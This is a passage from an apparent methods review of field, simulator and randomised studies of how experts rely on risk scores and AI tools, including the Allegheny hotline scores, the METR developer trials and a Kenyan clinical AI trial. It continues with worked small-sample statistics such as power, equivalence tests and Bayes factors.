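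Secrecy can also limit what a field study reports. A military or a company may refuse to publish how often its system fails, and outsiders then can't judge whether operators trust it too much. In a small profession, even a brief description can identify a participant. Fourteen of Koltai and colleagues' 15 pilots were men, so a quotation from "a female test pilot" would have identified the speaker to anyone who knew the programme. Researchers who can't release interviews or logs can still publish their questions, scoring rules and scenarios so that others can repeat the study elsewhere.

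### What simulators recover

A simulator lets researchers introduce dangerous errors safely, and it can make replication easier. The US nuclear regulator's research programme has the same simulator at two sites. It models a generic reactor, so the research doesn't rely on confidential details of any particular plant.

Researchers still have to impose control in a simulator. Watkins and colleagues explain that real operators can reach a safe outcome by many routes, so two participants who start with the same fault may soon face different situations. In their experiments, each participant worked with two members of the research team, who played the rest of the crew from a script. The team also removed the simulator's model of the plant's physics so that every participant would have the same experience. Earlier experiments in the programme cut the number of controls on the panels by 43% to make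 the work about as complex for novices as the full panels were for operators. These changes make participants easier to compare, but they remove the teamwork and improvisation that a crew would need in a real emergency.

The table compares typical studies in the three settings. The sample sizes reflect the studies described so far.

| | Laboratory | Simulator | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High: researchers fix the task and assign people to conditions at random | Moderate to high: everyone can start with the same scenario, but experts may take it in different directions | Low: traffic, rules, training and software vary |
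| Stakes | None, or a small bonus or penalty | Professional pride, and sometimes a colleague's opinion, but no physical harm | Injury, harm to others or damage to a career |
| Failure exposure | As frequent as researchers like, often 15% to 50% of cases | Planned, usually one to several per session, with only the first a real surprise | Whatever occurs, which may be less than one failure per person |
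| Ground truth | Known in advance | Known for planted events, though several responses may be acceptable | Often late, incomplete or missing |
| Sample size | Dozens to hundreds, mostly students or online workers | About 4 to 25 experts | About 15 to 20 experts, occasionally more than 100 in a survey |

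## Can a study of real work still show cause and effect?

In most live work, researchers can't safely give experts wrong advice to see who acts on it, but machines sometimes give wrong advice by accident. If records show both what a machine displayed and what it should have displayed, researchers can treat the accident as a natural experiment and analyse it almost as if they had planned it. They can also randomise something less dangerous than errors, such as whether an expert may use the machine on a particular case.

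### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool uses public records about the family to predict whether the county will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score that either prediction gives for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

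The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. They excluded reports on which workers had no choice, such as those the law requires the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports.

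The fault allows two comparisons. Suppose two reports both display a score of 12, but the correct score for the second is 17. A worker who relies only on the displayed score will treat them alike. If workers investigate reports like the second more often, they must be using other information, such as what the caller said. Now suppose the correct score for two reports is 17, but one displays 17 and the other 9. If workers investigate reports like the first more often, the difference measures how much they rely on the displayed score.

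In the first comparison, workers did use other information. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Their choices also look sound, since more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others.

In the second comparison, the displayed number seemed to make little difference. Among reports that should have required a supervisor's approval to drop, workers investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

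### What the fault leaves uncertain

A worker who never looked at the score would produce a similar pattern, because the call and the family's records reflect the true risk whatever the screen shows. Better evidence that workers used the tool comes from comparing decisions before and after its introduction in August 2016. Of the reports that should have received a removal score of 18 or more, workers investigated 58% before and 71% after. But if the displayed scores caused this increase, it should have been smaller where the fault hid a high score.

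Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a second paper with the same main title and offered two explanations. The first is that most of these reports still showed fairly high scores, since only 10% were off by more than five points. The second is that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, in which case they adopted its approach to risk without depending on its scores.

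The fault was not random either, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the characteristics of the case. A query that wrongly returns zero can't change the score of a family with nothing on record, so families with wrong scores probably differed from the others in ways the correct score doesn't fully capture.

The evidence on scores that were too high is thin. In the reanalysis, only 41 reports wrongly required a supervisor's approval to drop. The odds that workers investigated them were about 2.4 times as high as for similar reports without the requirement (p = .02, above the researchers' threshold of .01). These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. This could be a sign of overreliance, but workers may have investigated to avoid an awkward conversation with a supervisor rather than because they trusted the score.

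Nobody measured the workers' trust, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against inferring it from the workers' decisions. A worker may trust the score as an estimate of long-term risk and still drop a report because the county has just investigated the family. The workers also had advantages that users of other tools may lack. They could look up the correct records, and many had made these decisions for years without a score. People hired after the tool arrived might be worse at spotting its errors.

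By the time the first paper appeared, the tool it described had been replaced. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the new version took over in December 2018 and differed in its data, its display and the outcome it predicted. Later versions predict only removal from home. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that a high score for being reported again could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

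### Later studies of child-welfare scores

A more recent natural experiment arose because one county's software could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose morning teams investigated 50% of reports before the score arrived and 45% afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 52% to 50%. The morning rate fell by three percentage points more, and that difference is the estimated effect of the score. In the actual data, the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time.

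Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also randomised access to such scores, by household, for 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide whom to investigate. The teams knew that scores would be available for only some families. Looking at a score was voluntary, but the teams' notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

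Children in households with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of harm built from hospital records was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = .046). Because teams didn't always look at the score, this understates its effect where they did:

- effect where teams used the score = effect of access ÷ share of cases in which they used it

This gives 0.05 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.07 standard deviations, assuming that a score nobody looks at changes nothing.

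The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history and left the teams more time to discuss what was new in the report. A researcher who only counted how often teams acted on high scores would have concluded that they ignored the tool, and would have missed the benefit to children.

In another randomised trial, experts did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The two trials involved different decisions, so their results don't conflict.

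These later studies support firmer conclusions about the effect of a score than the Allegheny fault does. But they varied whether experts had a score, not whether it was right, so they can't show whether experts notice when a score is wrong. The Allegheny data remain useful for that question despite their flaws.

### A coin flip for every programming task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised individual tasks instead of people. They work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and recruited 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and use. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years.

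Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks in all, which took about two hours each. Other developers usually reviewed the result before it became part of the project, so a developer who did careless work could lose time and reputation.

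Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task, although developers still had some freedom over how much to do within it. Some earlier field studies had instead counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can increase both without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). For a task that takes an hour without AI, developers expected to need 46 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 48, and actually needed 71.

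The developers timed themselves, and they knew when AI was allowed. Several said taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was useful. The developers also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips. If they did the AI-forbidden tasks while fresh, the AI-allowed ones would have taken longer for that reason alone. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out.

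### Beliefs about speed are not trust

Because Becker and colleagues recorded both the forecasts and the results in minutes, they could show that the developers badly misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took. The developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others.

The developers' judgment barely improved with experience, perhaps because they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. A rail signaller can see the software set a bad route, but a developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken an hour without it.

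These beliefs are about speed, which is only one of the things a developer might trust AI to deliver. Many of the developers expected it to save time without trusting its code. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line the AI wrote. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, but this doesn't show that they trusted it to save time. Some had said that working with AI took less effort, and a developer may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer.

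### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers' choices about taking part distorted the data.

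Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who joined could still keep tasks out of the trial, and between 30% and 50% said they had done this to avoid working on them without AI. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," one wrote. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, but METR mainly blames their growing expectations of AI.

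Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and halves the time for the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining six take five and a half hours with AI instead of six, and the trial would find a saving of only 8%. The coin flip is still fair, but it covers only the tasks that the developer submits.

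The problem would be worse in a study of trust, which would lose the people and tasks that depend most on AI. Refusals can be informative, so researchers should also record which tasks people withhold and why. But refusing to give up a tool doesn't prove that someone trusts its answers, any more than continuing to use Cursor did.

METR is considering several changes to the design. It could run shorter trials with higher pay. It could give everyone fixed tasks, though this would make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

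Forbidding AI less often might also help. If researchers forbade it on one task in ten instead of half, developers would have less reason to refuse or to withhold work, but the study would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision. This assumes that task times vary equally with and without AI, in which case the number of tasks needed is proportional to 1 ÷ (p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks without AI. This is 4 when p is 0.5 and 11.1 when p is 0.1.

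### One judge and 103 clinicians

Courts in parts of the United States use a score called the Public Safety Assessment to help judges decide whether to release people before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave the judge the score in a random selection of cases. In the early data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Randomising many cases can show how the score affected this judge, but not whether another judge would ignore it or follow it closely.

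Even the judge's decision must be defined carefully. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from a later trial of the same score in Utah, sometimes calls a decision "release" when the judge did not require cash bail, though the defendant may not go free. A researcher who relied on jail records could therefore mistake a judge who followed the score for one who overrode it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a clinical trial in Kenya that looked more closely at whether experts followed the AI. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read their notes during each consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which they could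 accept or ignore. The clinicians knew whether they had the AI, but their patients did not.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, meaning the model had found a critical problem. The panel rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered these decisions unjustified in 72% of cases.

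Underreliance looks like a bigger problem here than overreliance, because much of the AI's advice was good but clinicians followed little of it in full. But these percentages describe only the clinicians who had the AI, so they don't show cause and effect, even with random assignment. A clinician who changed a prescription after a red signal might have changed it anyway. The percentages also don't measure trust, since a clinician may believe the advice but know that the patient can't afford the test it recommends.

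### Carry-over and the choice of what to randomise

Each of these studies varied something different.

| Study | What varied | Did the experts know? | What it recorded about reliance or belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Accuracy of the score, through a fault | Not at first | Decisions to investigate |
| Grimon and Mills | Access to the score, at random by household | Yes | Decisions, and whether teams noted the score |
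| Imai and colleagues | Access to the score, at random by case | Yes, from whether they received a score | The judge's decisions |
| Becker and colleagues | Permission to use AI, at random by task | Yes | Forecasts and later estimates of time saved |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Access to AI, at random by clinician | Yes | How far clinicians followed red signals |

None of them had trust itself as a main outcome, though asking for a rating at the end would have cost little.

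Randomising tasks or cases gets more data from a few experts, because each person works under both conditions. However, the 246 tasks that 16 developers did in METR's first trial may not count as 246 independent results. The main danger is carry-over, where one task affects the next. One developer in the trial learnt from Cursor about a testing function in the project that he hadn't known existed, and he could then use it in later tasks without AI. If such lessons make AI-forbidden tasks faster, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps. The judge in Wisconsin could likewise have learnt which facts raise the score and started to give them more weight even in cases without a score.

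METR's second trial had a more literal kind of carry-over, because some developers worked on another task while they waited for an AI agent to finish. This made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

Grimon and Mills prevented one kind of carry-over by randomising households. A family reported again kept its original assignment, so families without a score never received one during the trial. In an earlier trial elsewhere, researchers randomised by team and day, so families with repeated reports became more likely to have a score at some point. But the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial still discussed families with and without scores, and could have carried habits from one group to the other.

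Research on trust often needs to study carry-over itself, because trust builds up and breaks down from one task to the next. People can't switch off their trust when they are randomly assigned to work without AI for two hours. Randomising tasks can show how AI affects the work at hand. To find out how months of using a reliable or an unreliable system change people's trust, researchers have to randomise people or teams and keep each in one condition throughout.

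Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because they couldn't realistically switch back and forth without carrying over what they had learnt from the AI. This made the results less precise, because clinicians differ, and so do clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the AI saw 329 of the 353 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. This imbalance may be why treatment failed slightly more often with the AI in the raw figures, while the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Neither difference is convincing, and the trial was large enough to detect only a halving of the failure rate. Clinicians at the same clinic could also discuss cases with one another, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI.

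### When the results describe an old tool

A trial in live work can take years from planning to publication, and developers keep improving the tool in the meantime. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a benchmark for that time, because newer models are likely to reason better. Clinicians might follow a better model more often, or they might keep ignoring it because of their experience with the old one.

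METR published its first results within weeks of the last tasks, but they were already going out of date. During 2025, developers increasingly adopted agents that carry out whole tasks, and some told METR that they now chose different work to suit the agents. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. The gap between what developers believed and the measured times may last longer, because it is still hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI. But newer tools may have made the developers' optimistic forecasts accurate, and the only way to find out is to compare forecasts with measured times again.

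Repeating a trial with the same people helps separate changes in the tool from differences between participants. Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. The original group was 19% slower with AI in the first trial, and these ten were an estimated 18% faster with it in the second. Better tools are a plausible explanation, but the developers had also gained experience with AI, and they may have withheld the tasks on which it would have helped them most.

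## How should a study of a dozen experts be read?

Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, 13 pilots flew with the simulated drones, and eight crews worked in the nuclear simulator. With samples this small, a reader can easily mistake a result that missed statistical significance for evidence of no effect, or trust the size of an effect because it reached significance. A few calculations, most of them simple, help to avoid both mistakes.

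### What 13 pilots can detect

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. They call a result significant if a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

Suppose 13 pilots rate their trust in a drone on a seven-point scale, once after a mission in which another drone misbehaved and once after a faultless mission. The standard deviation of the differences between each pilot's two ratings measures how much the change in trust varies from pilot to pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change (80% power), the study needs a true average change of about 0.85 standard deviations. With eight crews, it needs about 1.2. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points, trust has to drop by nearly 0.8 points for the pilots and about 1.1 points for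 the crews.

| People or crews, each compared with themselves | True effect needed for 80% power | Smallest observed effect that reaches significance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A study of 13 pilots is a decent test for a large effect but a poor one for a small effect. If a faulty drone lowers trust in its neighbours by 0.3 standard deviations of the change in trust, a study of this size has about a 17% chance of detecting it, so about five in six such studies would find nothing significant.

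Researchers sometimes calculate power after a study, using the effect they observed. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, reject this because the observed effect is unreliable in a small study, and because researchers often use the calculation to excuse a result that missed significance. They recommend taking the effect size from outside the study, for example from earlier research. A power figure, such as the 0.94 for the nuclear experiments, is therefore only as reliable as the source of its assumed effect size.

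### A drop of 0.3 points

Suppose the 13 pilots' trust falls by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The uncertainty follows in three steps:

- standard error = 0.9 ÷ √13 = 0.25
- margin = 2.18 × standard error = 0.54
- 95% interval = 0.3 ± 0.54, or from −0.24 to 0.84

The multiplier is 2.18 for 13 people and falls towards 1.96 as samples grow. The drop is not significant (p = .25) because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a drop of 0.84 points, which could be enough to make a pilot stop using a good drone. The data are consistent with no effect, a worrying drop or a slight rise in trust.

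Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, points out that people routinely draw conclusions from nonsignificant results without asking whether the data could have distinguished between competing theories. Researchers can check this with an interval, an equivalence test or a Bayes factor.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether they can rule out every effect large enough to matter. They first have to name the smallest effect they care about in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower limit. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, a pair of one-sided tests, one against effects above the upper limit and one against effects below the lower limit. Researchers can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether all of it lies between the limits. The interval is 90% because each test has a 5%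 error rate.

Suppose the researchers decided beforehand that a change of less than half a point would not matter. The 90% interval for the invented pilots runs from −0.14 to 0.74, which includes both zero and values above 0.5, so they can't conclude that the effect exists or that it is negligible. To conclude that it is negligible with 13 pilots and this much variation, they would need an observed average change within about 0.06 points of zero. With the same average and spread as now, they would need 57 pilots.

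With a limit of one point instead of half a point, the results from the same 13 pilots would pass easily. Researchers therefore have to choose the limit before they see the data, and they need a reason for it. In *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018), Harms and Lakens use a limit of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Trust questionnaires have no such threshold. A sensible one would be the drop in trust at which operators begin to use a system differently, but someone would have to measure that first.

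A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that there is no effect and that there is one. For the second, the researchers must specify which effects are plausible. Suppose they choose a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If there is no effect, the averages from repeated studies would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the height of the resulting curve at 0.3 is 0.78. If there is an effect of the kind described, the averages would scatter more widely, with a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56, and the height at 0.3 is 0.62.

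- Bayes factor for no effect = 0.78 ÷ 0.62 = 1.3

This simplified version treats the spread of 0.9 points as known exactly. A factor of 1 means the data favour neither hypothesis, and by convention a factor of at least 3 counts as substantial evidence. A reader who thought beforehand that an effect was three times as likely as no effect should now think it 2.4 times as likely (3 ÷ 1.26), which is only a small change. If the researchers had considered larger effects plausible and set the curve's standard deviation at a full point, the factor would be 2.1, so they should also justify this choice before seeing the data.

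The three methods can disagree because they test different things. Harms and Lakens analyse an imaginary trial in which 664 patients with back pain either take a meditation class or wait for one. Pain falls by 1.9 millimetres more in the class, which is not a significant difference (p = .10), yet the equivalence test comfortably rules out any effect of 9 millimetres or more. The Bayes factor for no effect, compared with an effect like that of other psychological treatments, is 2.95, short of substantial evidence. Even with a large sample, then, researchers can rule out effects above a certain size but can't conclude that there was no effect.

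### Two null results are not better than one by default

*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can be misleading to say a null finding has held up because a second experiment with few participants, like the first, found nothing. A project that repeated experiments in cancer biology included 15 effects that the original researchers had treated as absent. The project counted a replication as successful if both results were nonsignificant, and 11 of the 15 passed.

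Pawel and colleagues then applied equivalence tests with a generous limit of 0.74 standard deviations, and only four of the 15 pairs passed. Only one pair passed when they required a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies. In most of the other pairs, both studies were inconclusive. Under the original rule, researchers could "replicate" almost any null result by using so few subjects that nothing could reach significance.

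The same caution applies to experts. Suppose the drone experiment were repeated with another 13 pilots and again found no significant loss of trust in the good drones. The repetition would be useful mainly because a reader could combine the two sets of data into one narrower interval. With 26 pilots and the same average and spread, the invented interval would run from −0.06 to 0.66. That is much more informative, and because most of the interval is above zero, it suggests an effect, even though each study alone would have reported no significant one.

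### Why 312 ratings are not 312 pilots

Each of the 13 pilots in the drone experiment flew with 24 drones. If every pilot rated every drone, there would be 312 ratings, which looks like a respectable sample. But some pilots give high ratings to everything and some give low ones, so a pilot's 24th rating adds little to what the first 23 have already revealed about him. The design effect measures the loss:

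- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r
- equivalent number of independent ratings = all ratings ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of ratings per person, and r is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.5 = 12.5, and the 312 ratings are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Asking each pilot for 100 ratings would produce 1,300 ratings, equivalent to about 26 independent ones, so past a certain point only adding pilots helps.

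This calculation applies to estimates of an average, such as how much fighter pilots trust these drones. Repeated ratings are far more useful for comparing two conditions within each person, because a pilot who rates everything two points higher than his colleagues does so in both conditions, so the two points cancel out.

Suppose pilots' usual levels of trust have a standard deviation of one point, and each pilot's ratings also vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of one point. In the drone experiment, each pilot encountered 12 good drones that flew beside a faulty one and eight in faultless missions. The standard error of the difference between the two is √((1/12 + 1/8) ÷ 13), or 0.13 points. If the researchers had instead recruited 26 pilots and shown each half only one kind of mission, lasting differences between pilots would no longer cancel out, and the standard error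 would be √((1 + 1/12 + 1 + 1/8) ÷ 13), or 0.41. The first design is therefore three times as precise with half as many pilots.

This calculation assumes that a faulty drone affects every pilot's trust equally. If the effect varies between pilots with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error rises to 0.19, and more ratings from the same pilots cannot bring it below 0.5 ÷ √13, or 0.14. Estimating how pilots in general react more precisely than that requires more pilots.

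### When nobody in the sample does it

Small studies often produce sentences like "none of the participants overtrusted the system". Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no cases among n people. They had drug trials in mind, but the arithmetic is the same:

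- 95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 13 people, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or 21%. If a fifth of all pilots overtrusted the system, a random group of 13 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Lowering the limit to 5% would require 59 pilots with no cases of overtrust.

When no one in a study shows a behavior, a well-known shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate is to divide 3 by the number of people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" only for samples above 30, and for 13 people it gives 23%, which is slightly too high. The same guide also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked, which matters more than the arithmetic. Thirteen pilots who each met one error had one chance apiece to overtrust the system, so the finding that none of them did rests on 13 observations.

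### Small professions

These formulas assume that the participants come from a very large population, which is not true of every profession. Suppose only 20 pilots in the country are qualified on an aircraft, and researchers test 13 of them, chosen at random. They have seen most of the people their conclusion is about, and can narrow their margin with the finite-population correction:

- correction = √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

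With N = 20 pilots and n = 13 participants, the finite population correction is √(7 ÷ 19), or 0.61. It shrinks the margin of error from 0.54 points to 0.33, so the interval becomes −0.03 to 0.63. For a sample of 13 from the roughly 500 F-16 pilots in the collision-avoidance surveys, the correction would be 0.99, which would barely change the margin.

The upper limit on how many pilots could be overtrusting the system, when none of the 13 studied did, also falls. If three of the 20 pilots overtrusted it, the chance of choosing 13 and missing all three would be (7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18), or 3%. For two such pilots it would be 11%. At the 95% level, then, at most two of the 20 could be overtrusting the system, which is 10% instead of 21%. *Missing data as data* makes the general point with crime reports, where no burglaries among 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence than none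 among 10%.

Researchers should use the correction sparingly. It covers only the 20 pilots who hold the qualification now, so it is right for a squadron commander who wants to know about this squadron, but not for a designer who cares about the pilots of the next decade. It doesn't work for volunteers, who may differ from the seven who stayed away. It also removes only the uncertainty about which pilots took part. Each pilot's rating would vary from day to day, so testing all 20 once would still leave some uncertainty, even though the formula would give a margin of zero.

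### Why significant effects tend to be too large

Small studies usually overestimate the size of the effects they detect, so a significant result doesn't mean the effect is strong. As the table above shows, 13 people have to change by at least 0.60 standard deviations on average to produce a significant result. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant study of that size in the right direction will report at least double the true effect. Studies that came closer to 0.3 will have missed significance and may never be published.

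Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a serious problem once power falls below 50%. A study of 13 pilots has 17% power to detect an effect of 0.3, so its significant results would be about 2.5 times the true effect on average. When power is below 10%, a significant result also has a fair chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

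A sample that looks large can have the same problem if the effect it is meant to detect is small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the other parents 48%. Other research on births has found that such differences are usually around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign one time in five.

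The exaggeration ratio is an average over many imagined studies, so dividing one study's result by it doesn't recover the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and that researchers should test against a minimum effect instead of zero. Testing against a minimum effect would improve new studies, but a reader who has only an old article and a significant p-value still benefits from knowing which way the estimate probably errs.

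### Twenty-two drone operators

Two experiments by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory show how these calculations work on real studies. In the first, reported in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) wanted a dependable way to raise and lower operators' trust that they could use to study fatigue. Twenty-two qualified drone operators spent an hour in the Army's training simulator. Their main task was to search a crowded area for a wanted person. A target identification aid also reported armoured vehicles, which the operators had to confirm or deny. The aid's alerts were false 10% of the time for half of the operators and 30% of the time for the other half.

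Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected operators to trust the more accurate aid more, by one standard deviation. They planned to recruit 34 operators, which would have given them 80% power to detect an effect that large. The pandemic interrupted recruitment, leaving them with 22 operators and about 60% power. The difference they observed was under 0.2 standard deviations, and neither of two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference.

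One reported result, "t(20) = 3.0, p = .77", can't be right. A t of 3.0 with 20 degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise) gives a p-value of .007. A t of 0.30 gives .77, so the decimal point in the t is probably misplaced. The table of participants also contains an error, since it lists an average age of 35.6 for everyone but 28.5 and 28.1 for the two halves. Neither error changes the conclusion, but a reader who looked only at the t would draw the opposite one.

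If the t was 0.30, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to just under 1.0. The experiment counts against the very large effect the researchers expected, but an effect of 0.5 would fit the data well. Experienced operators may still care how accurate an aid is. The participants may have paid this aid little attention because using it was a secondary task, and the difference between 10% and 30% false alerts may have been hard to notice within an hour.

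Wilson and colleagues also report that operators with the better aid gave significantly higher ratings on two single questions: whether the system analysed problems consistently, and whether they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. These tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach, and the study's full questionnaires showed no difference. With many questions, as in the survey of rail signallers, a few will reach significance by chance.

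The researchers sorted operators into three levels of fatigue and concluded that the most tired reacted most strongly to the aid's accuracy, a finding the report's summary emphasises. Trust differed between the good and the poor aid by 5.02 points among the very tired, 1.38 among the moderately tired and 0.41 among the least tired. But the 22 operators were split across six groups (two aids by three levels of fatigue), averaging fewer than four per group. The overall difference of 2.27 points is the unweighted average of the three figures, so the very tired operators carry a third of the weight however few of them there were.

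The study also classed fatigue scores of 0 to 1 as low, 1 to 2 as medium and 3 to 4 as high, which leaves out scores between 2 and 3. The operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so a frustrating aid could have tired them, rather than tiredness changing how they saw the aid. Gelman and Carlin would expect a significant interaction in such small groups to shrink in a replication. The result is a reason to run the fatigue study the researchers were planning, with participants assigned to be rested or tired, but it is not yet an established finding about operators.

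### Seventeen aviators

The second experiment, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), had 17 Army aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, do four tasks at once on a computer, including tracking a target and managing fuel-like resources. They completed four five-minute trials. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, or accept a prompt's suggestion to do so. The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation once at the start, and their trust in this automation after every trial.

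Neither rating predicted how much the aviators used the automation (p-values ranged from .39 to .99). Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do.

That conclusion is cautious enough, but the data would also fit a moderate link. General readiness to trust has only one value per aviator, so the relevant sample is 17, and a correlation has to reach 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would have had about a 21% chance of detecting it. Earlier research suggests that questionnaire scores and behaviour are related but not closely, and this experiment is too small to rule that out.

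Each aviator rated their trust in this particular automation four times, which provides more data. But they gave each rating after a trial, so the study related their behaviour to an opinion they expressed later. They also had nothing to lose. In Chancey's experiment, trust helped to explain compliance only among people who faced a penalty, so we might expect a weak link between trust and use in a computer task without stakes.

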